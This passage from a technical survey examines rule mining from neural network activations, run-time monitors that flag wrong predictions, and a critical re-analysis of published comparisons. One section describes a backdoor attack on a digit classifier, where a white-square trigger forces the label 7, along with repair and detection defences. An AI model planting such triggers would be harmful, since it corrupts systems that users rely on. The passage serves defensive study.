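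A rule can have perfect precision and recall even if its neuron cannot affect the output. For example, the rule "this neuron is on, so there is a shadow" would be perfect if the neuron were above zero exactly when the image contained a shadow, even if all its outgoing weights were zero. A rule can also succeed through a coincidence in the data. If shadows appear mainly when the aircraft is left of the line, a neuron that tracks position will predict shadows too. Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues suggest checking whether the rules for different features overlap, which could expose some of these coincidences.

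They also made heatmaps of the pixels that most influence the neurons in a rule. For a visible centre line, the heatmap highlighted the line, and for a shadow it highlighted the shadow of the aircraft's nose. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to the feature and not just to something that accompanies it. It doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses those neurons to estimate the position, nor would a proof of $\sigma \Rightarrow P$, because the output might satisfy $P$ whatever the neurons' values. A researcher could test this by setting the neurons to the values they have on an image without a line and seeing how the output changes.

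### Concepts from a vision-language model

Labelling images by hand is slow, and each new feature requires labelling them again. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes its concepts from CLIP instead, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, and the vectors of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The average vector of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" represents the concept "metallic".

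The network under study has its own internal vectors, so the team learned a translation. If $z$ is the vector that the network computes for an image just before its final layer, $Mz + d$ should be close to CLIP's vector for the same image. Fitting $M$ and $d$ takes images but no concept labels. A property then compares two concepts, for example "wheels are more strongly present than ears". With $q_w$ and $q_e$ as the text vectors for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1, this means

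$$(Mz + d)\cdot(q_w - q_e) > 0.$$

This is linear in $z$. The network was a ResNet18, an image classifier whose final layer is linear, so "the network predicts truck" is also a set of linear inequalities. A solver could therefore check in seconds whether, within a box, every $z$ that leads to "truck" has more "wheels" than "ears". This property has the output in its precondition and the concept in its conclusion, the reverse of the taxiing requirement.

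Such a proof over a wide region would be stronger evidence than a correlation. If the final layer ignored the direction that separates wheels from ears, the solver could move $z$ along that direction until the property failed, without changing the class. However, Mangal and colleagues found that the properties hold only in small regions. They tried a box around all the vectors that the network labels as trucks, then a box around only the correct ones, then 11 smaller boxes based on inferred activation patterns. Violations became smaller as the boxes shrank, but only three boxes had none, two for trucks and one for cars. Each of those three contained a single input. Many violations may be harmless, since a box can contain vectors that no real image produces.

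The proofs also depend on the accuracy of the translation, which accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on new images. Mangal and colleagues state that their results are sound only relative to this reading of the concepts, and they restrict the method to concepts that CLIP represents well. Captions often mention wheels and ears but rarely "slightly left of the centre line", so a taxiing network would need its own check.

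Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, use the same translation to locate errors. They take an image that CLIP classifies correctly and the ResNet18 does not, then use CLIP to classify the ResNet18's translated vector for that image. If CLIP still finds the right class, the ResNet18 encoded the image well enough and the error arose in its final layer. If not, the error probably arose in the earlier layers. By this test, about 60% of ordinary misclassifications came from the final layer, while 90% of the errors under adversarial attack came from the earlier layers. A poor translation can make a sound vector look wrong, so the test may wrongly attribute some errors to the earlier layers.

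## Using learned rules at run time to flag wrong predictions

Decision-tree mining works for any postcondition that can be evaluated on the training data, including "the prediction is correct". A program called a *run-time monitor* can check the resulting rules on each new input and warn the user when a prediction is probably wrong. It is meant for use after deployment, when the right answers are not available.

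### Why nobody can prove a correctness rule

Write $\text{true}(x)$ for the right label of the input $x$. A rule for correct behaviour has the form

$$\sigma(x) \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = \text{true}(x).$$

To check a correctness rule, a verifier would have to search for an input that satisfies $\sigma$ and gets a wrong label. It can work with the network's output, but no formula gives the true label of an arbitrary image. Correctness rules therefore remain likely properties, supported only by labelled data.

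A verifier can prove part of a rule. If a pattern is supposed to imply that the network answers 5 and that this answer is correct, Gopinath and colleagues have the verifier check only that the network answers 5. Likewise, a verified class pattern used as a certificate guarantees which class the network predicts, but not that the prediction is correct.

In some domains, experts can specify the right answer for a whole region of inputs, as in the aircraft encounters where "clear of conflict" is always correct. Correctness in that region then depends only on the network's output, so it is possible to prove.

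### Prophecy's vote across layers

Prophecy, the rule-mining tool from the 2019 group, had not served as an error monitor until Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on labelled data and mark each input as passing or failing, depending on whether the prediction matches the label.
2. At each chosen layer, fit a decision tree that predicts "pass" or "fail" from the neuron values, which gives rules for correct and incorrect behaviour.
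3. Run the network on a new input and find out which kind of rule it satisfies at each layer. Each layer counts as one vote.
4. Report the majority verdict, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

For image classifiers, they use only the layers after the convolutional part.

The vote can tie, giving an "uncertain" verdict, only when the number of votes is even. None of the three-layer networks in the reported results produced an "uncertain" verdict, while a two-layer network produced 291 on 1,058 inputs. With two layers, a majority requires both to agree. The votes are also not independent, because each layer computes its values from the previous layer's, so a misleading input can affect several votes at once.

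In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues made the monitor faster by storing the decision tree itself, so the program follows one path through it instead of searching a list of rules. This reduced inference time by about 70% on average in their tests.

### Storing the patterns seen in training

A tree for correct and incorrect behaviour needs examples of failures. The monitor that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed does not, because it only checks whether the network has been in a similar state before:

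1. Choose a ReLU layer close to the output and run the network on the training data.
2. For each class, store the on/off states of the whole layer for every correctly classified image.
3. Add every combination that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ neurons.
4. For a new input, look up its combination in the set for the predicted class, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

The sets can be huge, so Cheng and colleagues store them as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent many on/off strings at once. Lookup time grows at most linearly with the number of neurons. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the class score.

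They choose $\gamma$ with a validation set. On MNIST, their network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The percentages they report fit a set of 10,000 images with 119 errors, which gives these counts:

| Distance $\gamma$ | Images flagged | Of these, misclassified | Share of the 119 errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (11%) | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (22%) | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (32%) | 16% |

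A larger $\gamma$ makes each alarm more credible but misses more errors. Even at $\gamma = 2$, two thirds of the alarms are false.

The monitor for German traffic signs covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. At $\gamma = 0$, it flagged a third of the images, far too many for a network with an error rate of about 3%. At $\gamma = 3$, it flagged 4.6%, and the network had misclassified 55% of those.

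Cheng and colleagues point out that an alarm always means the combination is absent from the enlarged training set. They argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. However, an alarm shows only that the combination is new, and on MNIST the prediction was correct for most new combinations.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a variant that records each neuron's smallest and largest values over the training data instead of its on/off state.

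### DeepInfer's conditions on the input

A third approach derives conditions on the input from the network's weights, without using training data. It comes from Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, whose tool is called DeepInfer. They adapt Dijkstra's *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition before a program step that guarantees a given result after it:

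1. Start from the postcondition that the network's output is at least 0.95.
2. Undo the last layer. If it ends in a sigmoid, which maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1, the sum must be at least $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. A least-squares inverse of the weight matrix turns this into a threshold for each neuron that feeds the layer.
3. Repeat this for the earlier layers until there is a threshold for each input feature.
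4. On validation data, count how often each feature violates its threshold, and average the counts over the features.
5. On new data, compare each feature's violations with this average. If more features lie above it than below, report "incorrect". If fewer do, report "correct". Otherwise, report "uncertain".

(The printed pseudocode compares a total over the validation set with the violations of the new data. A single new input can have at most one violation per feature, so the two counts have to be on a common scale for the comparison to make sense.)

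Despite their name, the resulting conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for the postcondition, and DeepInfer uses them as a heuristic. For example, consider a single linear layer that computes $x_1 - x_2$, with the postcondition that the result is at least 1. The least-squares inverse gives the conditions $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and $x_2 \ge -0.5$. The point (1, 5) satisfies both conditions but gives −4, which fails the postcondition, while (0, −2) violates both but gives 2, which meets it.

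The postcondition also doesn't test whether a prediction is correct. For a yes/no classifier with one output, a value of at least 0.95 means a confident "yes", so a confident and correct "no" fails the condition because its output is near 0.

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks for four tabular datasets covering diabetes diagnoses, house prices, bank customers and credit risks. They report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violations and the number of wrong predictions. But they appear to have compared totals across networks whose test sets range from 153 to 2,116 cases. A larger test set has more violations and more errors even if the two are unrelated, so the correlation does not show that violations identify the wrong predictions.

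DeepInfer's reported recall for accurate networks is 0.98, compared with 0.59 for SelfChecker, an earlier monitor. Recall here is the share of correct predictions that the tool accepts, so a tool that accepts everything scores 1. For one diabetes network, DeepInfer accepted 118 of 119 correct predictions, but also 33 of 34 wrong ones. Another table in the paper gives a different total for the same network, 108 accepted predictions.

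### What Pinconschi and colleagues could reproduce

Pinconschi and colleagues set out to reproduce the published results of DeepInfer and SelfChecker, then compare both with Prophecy on the same data. For each layer and class, SelfChecker estimates the density of the neuron values that the training examples produce. It raises an alarm if most of the selected layers place a new input in a different class from the one the network predicts.

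SelfChecker's results were reproduced on the only network its developers had supplied, a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier with about 80% accuracy. SelfChecker flagged 64.0% of the classifier's wrong predictions and 3.0% of its correct ones.

Pinconschi and colleagues could reproduce only some of the DeepInfer results. The main counts matched for the diabetes and house-price networks but not for the bank and credit ones. For the bank networks, even the number of correct predictions differed. The supplied scripts left out a branch of the code in some cases and read precomputed values from a file in others. Pinconschi and colleagues gave up on reproducing the second results table, which reports recall, because its labels for correct and incorrect predictions seemed to be reversed, two networks were swapped between folders, and some scripts were missing.

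They then prepared the tabular data again, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The nine credit networks, which had 99% accuracy in the paper by Ahmed and colleagues, were right on only 67 of the 100 new test cases.

The team had to modify both older tools, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, to run each on the other's type of data. SelfChecker's density estimates failed on the tabular networks until the team changed the calculation. DeepInfer could not process images, so they made it start from an inner layer and skip the layers it could not handle. Prophecy ran on both types of data, but its results varied between runs until they fixed the random seed.

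### The published ranking and an error in the counts

The comparison uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of wrong predictions that a monitor flags, FP the correct predictions it flags, TN the correct ones it accepts and FN the wrong ones it accepts. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Pinconschi and colleagues count "uncertain" verdicts as alarms. On the 29 tabular networks, they report average scores of 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy, and conclude that DeepInfer performs best overall.

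The reported error counts do not support this ranking. The monitor cannot change how many errors a network makes on a test set, but the first bank network is listed with 202 errors in the description of the networks, 648 in the DeepInfer results, 232 in the Prophecy results and 538 in the SelfChecker results.

The TP and FP values for DeepInfer and Prophecy seem to be swapped. Switching them back gives the right number of errors for all 30 networks, including the image classifier. With the corrected counts, the average MCC on tabular data is about −0.05 for DeepInfer, which would make it no better than guessing, and 0.21 for Prophecy. The mistake worked against Prophecy, which two of the study's authors, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, had helped develop.

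In SelfChecker's tabular results, all twelve bank networks have exactly 538 errors, although they actually make between 189 and 538. A network that gave every customer the same answer would probably make 538 errors, so the code may have misread the predictions. The printed counts are not enough to correct these results.

The image classifier allows a cleaner comparison, because SelfChecker's counts are consistent there. The network got 1,955 of the 10,000 test photographs wrong.

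| Monitor | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged | MCC as published | MCC recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,244 (64%) | 207 (3%) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer, adapted | 1,492 (76%) | 3,938 (49%) | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 186 (10%) | 91 (1%) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 1,423 (73%) | 1,511 (19%) | 0.50 | 0.47 |

SelfChecker is clearly the best on this network. Prophecy at first missed nine out of ten errors. Pinconschi and colleagues attribute this to the network's high accuracy on its training data, which left the trees few failures to learn from. Training the trees on a balanced set of passing and failing inputs made the monitor catch far more errors, but it also flagged far more correct predictions as wrong.

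The choice also depends on the time and memory available. SelfChecker took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory to analyse this network, then 23 minutes to check the test images. Prophecy took two minutes and 4 gigabytes for the analysis, then 26 seconds for the test images. One image network is too little evidence for a general ranking. The team also could not rule out that some of their test data had been used to train the tabular networks.

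### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

On the CIFAR-10 network, 86% of SelfChecker's alarms were correct. This figure depends heavily on the network being wrong on one input in five. A network reliable enough for a safety-critical task makes far fewer errors, so even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms on it.

In the replication, the monitor flagged 64% of wrong predictions and 3% of correct ones. If a network is wrong once in 1,000 predictions, 100 of every 100,000 predictions are wrong, and a monitor with these rates would flag 64 of them. It would also flag 3% of the 99,900 correct predictions, which is 2,997. Only 64 of the 3,061 alarms, about 2%, would be for wrong predictions.

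In general, if $e$ is the network's error rate, $t$ the share of wrong predictions flagged and $f$ the share of correct predictions flagged, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{t\,e}{t\,e + f\,(1-e)}.$$

Fewer than half the alarms are right when the error rate $e$ is below $f/(t+f)$, which is about 4.5% with the rates above. For half the alarms to be right on the network that errs once in 1,000 predictions, the monitor could flag at most about 0.06% of the correct predictions, about 47 times fewer than it does.

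The alarms are still informative, since a flagged prediction is about 21 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. They can be useful for triggering an easy second check, but are much less useful if every alarm makes a car brake or a doctor repeat an examination. The monitor also misses 36% of the errors, so an unflagged prediction may still be wrong.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these measurements come from test data that resemble the training data. Pinconschi and colleagues note that these monitors apply mainly to such data, but a deployed network may encounter new weather, a new camera or a new type of object.

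A decision tree is poorly suited to detecting inputs unlike its training data, because every input ends up at one of its leaves. A tree trained on daytime photographs still produces a result for a night-time one, using thresholds that may no longer mean anything. A monitor that stores training patterns can at least detect an unfamiliar state. Cheng and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms could show developers that the data has shifted, and give the example of a scooter that the network labels as a car. Their published error rates do not test this suggestion. An unfamiliar object can also produce a familiar pattern, and increasing $\gamma$ reduces false alarms but makes this more likely.

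A shift in the inputs also changes the share of alarms that are correct. If the network's error rate rose to 10% and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 70% of its alarms would be correct. But those rates come from familiar inputs and might not hold after a shift.

### Using rules to repair networks and detect poisoned inputs

A pattern for correct behaviour can also serve as a target for repair. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) compares the neuron states of a misclassified input with the highest-support pattern for the right class, and treats neurons that violate the pattern as potentially faulty. A solver then looks for small changes to those neurons' incoming weights that make the input satisfy the pattern while correctly classified examples continue to satisfy it. This needs far fewer constraints than tracing each change through to the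 output, but the pattern is only a likely property, so satisfying it does not guarantee the right label.

They tested this on a digit classifier with a *backdoor*. An attacker had added a small white square to some training images and labelled them 7, so that the network would label any image with the square as a 7. The network classified 10.38% of test images with the square correctly. Repair with patterns raised this by 1.81 percentage points. The 45.56-point improvement in the paper's abstract came from changing the last layer, where the solver used the correct labels as its target instead of patterns.

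*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the rules to detect poisoned images without changing the network. The method fits a decision tree to the last dense layer before the output, using test images, including a few poisoned ones with their true labels. A poisoned network is usually accurate on clean images, so most of its errors in this set come from the backdoor. The attacker's target is therefore probably the class whose misclassification rules cover the most images. If a new image satisfies one of these rules, the program blanks out the pixels that seem to contain the trigger and classifies the image again. Usman and colleagues report better detection and correction than two existing defences, NeuralCleanse and STRIP, on digits, photographs and traffic signs.

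Flagging wrong predictions on poisoned images is easier than predicting errors in general, because most of the failures have a single cause. But someone must first notice and label some poisoned images, and rules learned from one trigger may not detect another.

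## The Prophecy tool of 2025 and its test on a vision-language model

Prophecy began in 2019 as a prototype. Users had to edit its code to get a different kind of rule, then pass the result to a verifier by hand. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues released a version that runs from the command line, and they demonstrated it at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. One command mines rules and tests them on held-out data, another sends a rule to the verifier Marabou, and a third runs the vote across layers on new inputs.

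A user can ask for rules about the predicted class, whether the prediction is correct, or both. For any other postcondition, the user supplies a list of labels. The tool also accepts neuron values that another program has recorded, so it can analyse networks it cannot run itself.

### Thresholds instead of on and off

The 2019 rules could only require a neuron to be on or off. The new ones can also compare its value with a number, as the rules for runway features did:

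$$N_i(x) \ge V_i \quad\text{or}\quad N_i(x) \le V_i.$$

In the four-neuron network worked by hand, (2, 0) and (4, 3) turn on the same first-layer neurons but belong to different classes. A threshold can separate them, because N11 outputs 2 for (2, 0) and 1 for (4, 3). If (2, 0) is added to the five inputs of the earlier example, checking whether $v_{11}$ is above 1.5 is enough to separate the three "yes" inputs from the three "no" inputs.

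The resulting rule is false, because at (10, 8), $v_{11}$ is 2 and class 2 wins. Thresholds let a tree describe the data with fewer splits, but they also give it many more ways to fit the data by chance.

Prophecy still keeps only leaves without exceptions, so every reported rule has a training precision of 100%. Only the test figures are therefore evidence that it works. A related system, *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), uses a tree learner called C5.0 to derive rules that connect each layer to the next, whereas Prophecy's rules connect a single layer directly to the output.

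### What the proof loop proves

For a given class $c$, the tool picks the rule with the highest support and, as in the hand-worked example, limits the inputs and the layer's neurons to their ranges among the supporting training inputs. Marabou then gets one query for each rival class $c'$, where $F_l(x)$ stands for the neuron values at the rule's layer:

$$\exists x:\quad X_{\min} \le x \le X_{\max}, \quad V_{\min} \le F_l(x) \le V_{\max}, \quad F(x)_{c'} > F(x)_c.$$

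If Marabou shows that none of these queries has a solution, the tool reports the rule as proved.

This first attempt usually covers only part of the rule's region, although Gopinath and colleagues describe it as covering all of it. Every supporting input satisfies the rule's thresholds, so the neuron ranges lie within those thresholds and are often narrower. A false rule can therefore pass, as "N11 on" did earlier and as "if $v_{11} > 1.5$, class 1 wins" would. In the second rule's box, $v_{11}$ is at least 2 and $v_{12}$ is at most 2, so the sum entering N21 is at least 0.6 and class 1 always wins. The counterexample (10, 8) lies outside the box.

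The input ranges matter for images too. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in all the training images, so a single slightly grey corner pixel puts an image outside the box.

For ordinary images, the support roughly indicates how much the box covers. The chance that a new value falls outside the range of $n$ earlier values from the same source is at most $2/(n+1)$. With 4,332 supporting images, these chances add up to 37% across 784 pixels and ten neurons, so at least about 63% of new images that satisfy the rule should be in the box. With 917 images and 32 neurons, the sum is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee. The tool can measure this coverage, but Gopinath and colleagues give no figures.

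If this attempt fails, the tool fixes the layer's neurons to their values for a single supporting input, and then, if needed, fixes the network's inputs too. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the later layers receive only those neuron values, so the output must be the one the network gave for that supporting input. A proof at either stage therefore provides no more information than running the network once on that input. The 2019 repair copied only on/off states, so its rules still covered a whole region.

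### A rule for 5 that nearly restates the prediction

The main example is a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, followed by dense layers of 32 and ten neurons. Gopinath and colleagues asked for rules that imply a correct classification and listed three results.

| Rule for | Layer | Conditions | Training support | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correctly classified 5 | 10 neurons | 12 thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78% |
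| a correctly classified 2 | 32 neurons | 15 on/off states | 917 | 95% | 18% |
| a misclassified image | 32 neurons | 7 thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Marabou proved in 15 seconds, at the first attempt, that the rule for 5 implies the label 5 within its box. These are the conditions, leaving out a lower limit on neuron 3 and a looser limit on neuron 9:

| Neuron | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
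|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | ≤ 889 | ≤ 1,237 | ≤ 982 | ≤ 1,778 | ≤ 1,742 | > 2,203 | ≤ 1,197 | ≤ 1,389 | ≤ 1,232 | ≤ 2,664 |

The ten-neuron layer is almost certainly the output layer. It is the last layer in the network's description, it has one neuron per digit, and the rule for 5 requires a high value in neuron 5. The two digit classifiers that Usman and colleagues repaired also ended in ten neurons.

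If so, these ten values are the class scores, and the table shows that 5 scores higher than eight of the other nine classes. The exception is 9, because the thresholds would allow a score of 2,600 for 9 and 2,300 for 5. The narrower ranges in the box may rule this out, and the short proof time suggests that Marabou had to prove little else.

The rule is therefore close to "the score for 5 is the highest, so the predicted class is 5". It selects reliable predictions, since every test image that satisfied it was a correctly classified 5. But a simple confidence threshold works the same way, by accepting a prediction only if the highest score is far above the others.

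The tool's selection method makes such a result likely. In this example, it chose the rule with the highest support across all layers, and a few conditions on the output layer can cover most of a class. A user who wants an informative proof has to exclude that layer.

### A partial proof for 2

The rule for 2 is more informative because it concerns a hidden layer. It requires seven neurons to be on and eight to be off. Marabou ruled out the labels 4 to 9 within the box, but the queries for 0, 1 and 3 timed out. The whole process took 20 minutes.

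Even the six successes depend on how the code poses its queries. The printed algorithm adds a condition for each rival class and never removes it. If the code does the same, the query for class 4 is a search for an image on which classes 0, 1, 3 and 4 all beat class 2, which is much easier to rule out than an image on which class 4 alone has to beat it. The three timeouts were also the first three queries, which would happen in one of 84 cases if three of the nine queries failed at random.

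The same mistake would affect the proof for 5. Once Marabou had shown that 0 cannot beat 5, a query that still required 0 to beat 5 would have no solution, even if 9 could beat 5.

However, the released code must differ from the printed algorithm, which stops at the first timeout and would never have reached label 4. The printed version also reverses the comparison between the two classes, but the code may pose the queries correctly.

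About one in 19 of the test images that satisfied the rule for 2 was not a correctly classified 2. If the network mistakenly labelled such an image as a 2, the image is consistent with the claim that the pattern implies the label 2. If the network gave it any other label, the image is a counterexample to the general rule, found without a verifier. Gopinath and colleagues do not report how many exceptions were of each kind.

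The 2025 paper also describes how to run the tool on ACAS Xu, using the same 384,221 inputs as in 2019 but split into training and test sets. It gives no proof results or times that could be compared with those from Reluplex.

### Predicting when CLIP is wrong

Gopinath and colleagues then tried a much larger model, CLIP. It can classify an image without special training by comparing it with several captions and choosing the closest one, which is known as *zero-shot classification*. CLIP correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks. The researchers used all 97 errors and 400 of the correct cases to look for rules that distinguish the two.

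CLIP's image encoder is a transformer that cuts each image into 256 patches and represents each patch by a *token*, a list of 1,024 numbers. One more token represents the whole image. The team recorded all the tokens at one point in the 18th layer, which gave $257 \times 1{,}024 = 263{,}168$ values per image. Prophecy took 81 seconds to extract rules from these values.

The reported percentages fit a test set of 100 images that CLIP classified correctly and 49 that it did not. This gives the following counts:

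| Rule | Conditions | Matching training images | Matching test images, CLIP right | Matching test images, CLIP wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 6 | 277 of 300 | 69 of 100 | 34 of 49 |
| CLIP is wrong | 3 | 21 of 48 | 7 of 100 | 4 of 49 |

The rule for correct answers applies to 69% of the images that CLIP got right and 69% of those it got wrong. Its precision is 66.99%, about the same as always guessing "right", since CLIP got 67.11% of all the test images right. The rule for errors flags 11 images, of which 4 are errors, while 11 images picked at random would contain 3.6 on average.

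The test used only 149 images, so it does not exclude a weak effect. The true rates behind the two 69% figures could differ by as much as about 15 percentage points. But the data show no sign that either rule works on new images.

The perfect precision in training is not surprising with so many neuron values to choose from. Even if the labels "right" and "wrong" had nothing to do with those values, two or three of the 263,168 neurons would be expected to have six lowest or six highest values that all belong to errors, although only 48 of the 348 training images are errors. A tree could isolate these six errors with a single threshold, and further splits can enlarge such groups or remove images labeled "right" from them.

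The problem may be worse if the values are numbered token by token, because each condition then concerns one number at one particular patch. The first condition in both rules would concern a patch near the centre. If the car were parked slightly further to the left, that patch would contain something different, even if CLIP recognised the car just as easily.

Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM [vision-language model] behavior", and the abstract for the 2026 demonstration still refers to this potential. Their summary score averages the training and test results for F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. This obscures how poorly the rules did on new images. For the "right" rule, F1 was 96% in training and 68% on the test images, which averages to 82%. A rule that accepted every test image would have an F1 of 80% on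 them.

The reason for trying CLIP was also not strong. Gopinath and colleagues cited reports of *massive activations*, a few values in large transformers that are far greater than the rest, as their motivation. But *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had found that in this type of CLIP model these values stay nearly the same from image to image and act as constants. Values that hardly change cannot separate CLIP's correct answers from its errors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar stability across inputs in the language model Qwen3-4B.

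### Four cases instead of two

In an appendix, Gopinath and colleagues tried to improve the rules by treating cars and trucks separately. The implied test counts are as follows.

| Case | Test images in this case | Test images that satisfy its rule | Of these, actually in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, classified correctly | 50 | 44 | 26 |
| Car, misclassified | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| Truck, classified correctly | 50 | 46 | 27 |
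| Truck, misclassified | 28 | 7 | 3 |

This seems better at first sight. Of the images that satisfy the rule for correctly classified cars, 59% are correctly classified cars, compared with 34% of all test images.

The tree can achieve this just by recognising cars. Its first split tests a single number, apparently in the token for the whole picture, and separates the two car rules from the two truck rules. CLIP classified 50 of the 71 cars in the test images correctly, so someone who knew only that an image showed a car could predict that CLIP had classified it correctly and be right 70% of the time. For trucks, the same prediction would be right 64% of the time, compared with 59% for the mined rule.

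So the variant suggests that this layer distinguishes cars from trucks, but it doesn't suggest that the layer can be used to predict CLIP's mistakes. The two error rules together found 4 of the 49 errors, as before.

### Mining rules from transformers in 2026

Rules for transformers have worked better when they predict the model's answer, not whether the answer is right. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, studied language models that had learned to sort texts, for instance into spam and ordinary messages. Their main experiments used models with 0.8 billion parameters:

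1. Translate the model's internal state at each position in the text into scores for the words in its vocabulary, and keep the highest-scoring words.
2. Pool these words over all positions and several layers, so that each word is either present or absent for a given text.
3. Select the 16 words whose presence differs most between the model's two answers.
4. Fit a short logical rule or a weighted sum to the model's answers.

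Pooling avoids the dependence on position in the CLIP rules. The words are labels for internal states and don't have to appear in the text. For example, the variable "amazing" is active at "soooo" in "the 1st twilight is soooo bad".

The weighted sums, which are only likely properties, matched the model's answer on an average of 88.8% of new texts across six yes/no tasks. They did best on spam, at 98.3%, and worst on sarcasm, at 75.0%. Always giving the more common answer matched 50% to 57%, depending on the task, and rules based on 16 words in the text itself averaged 71.7%.

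High agreement between the rules and the model does not establish that the rules describe how the model decides. On 281 new texts that the model got wrong, the rules made the same mistake 66.2% of the time. When Gao and colleagues kept the selected words but fitted the weights to the true labels instead, the figure was still 63.7%. The rules may therefore share many of the model's errors because the same texts are difficult for both.

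In another experiment, a separate small model predicted the 16 variables from the text. It got all of them right for only 17% of the texts, yet the same rules then agreed with the original model more often, 93.3% of the time. The small model had also received the original model's answers during training, so its mistakes about the variables could push the rules towards those answers.

Another approach is to build rules into the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, which adds a layer to an image transformer and trains it so that its neurons output values close to 0 or 1. A rule learner then learns rules from these values. The rules describe the added layer, so they do not explain how the original transformer reached its answers.

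In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) look for neurons that affect a model's answer, with arithmetic problems as one of their main tests. They replace a neuron's value with a baseline, such as its average, and see whether a correct answer becomes wrong. To save time, they test neurons in groups, discard the groups with little effect and divide the others. Compared with an exhaustive search, this found 97% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of the computation.

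For each influential neuron, Sovrano and colleagues then learn a rule that predicts when replacing its value changes the outcome. The rule's conditions are readable facts about the problem, such as "the first operand is divisible by 3". Across six combinations of model and task, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found 1,749 influential neurons. Of these, 399 (23%) had a rule that predicted the effect well on new cases, with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70. For the rest, they could show that the neuron matters but could not reliably describe when.

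## How inferred properties differ from specifications

A specification states what a system should do, whereas an inferred property describes what a trained network does, even when the network is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues nevertheless proposed in 2019 that their patterns "can act as formal specifications", and later papers used the word "specification" in their titles. Software engineers had long before faced the same question of whether properties inferred from ordinary programs can serve as specifications.

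### Mined invariants record bugs too

An *invariant* is a statement that holds whenever a program reaches a given point, such as "the counter is never negative". Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, looks for *likely invariants*. It runs a program on test inputs, records the values of the variables, and tests statements of certain fixed forms against them, such as "x is at most y" or "x is always one of a few values". It reports the statements that no run violated.

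Suppose a function returns the number of days in a month, but its programmer forgot leap years. If the tests leave out February, Daikon could report "the result is 30 or 31". This is false of the program, and a test on February would refute it. If the tests cover February, Daikon could report "the result is 28, 30 or 31". This is true of the program for every input, but it describes the bug, and a corrected function would violate it by returning 29 for February in a leap year.

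Houdini and ICE add a checker to the guessing. Houdini starts with a large set of candidate statements, deletes those that the checker cannot prove when it assumes the others, and repeats this until all the remaining ones hold. In ICE, a learner proposes an invariant, and if it fails, the checker returns a state that the invariant must include, a state that it must exclude, or a pair of states where including the first means including the second. The pairs are needed for loops, where the checker can often establish only that one state leads to another. A feed-forward network has no loops, so ordinary counterexamples are enough. Gopinath and colleagues similarly considered adding each counterexample to the data and rerunning the tree learner, but they noted that this might need too many verifier calls.

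A checker would reject "30 or 31" but accept "28, 30 or 31", because the second matches how the program behaves.

Inferred properties differ from specifications in what a violation shows. A run that violates a likely invariant refutes the invariant, whereas a program that violates its specification is treated as faulty. For example, *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) calls a network "buggy" if it does not map the given inputs to the required outputs. People do sometimes change a specification after a violation, as the ACAS Xu team did when it decided that the behaviour of 35 networks was acceptable, but that was the team's own decision about what the system should do.

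### What people can write down without looking at the network

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the kinds of specification that exist for networks, on the grounds that verification means most when the specification is good. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) divides a verification problem into a system $S$, the environment $E$ in which it operates, and a specification $\varphi$ of correct behaviour. The question is whether

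$$S \parallel E \models \varphi,$$

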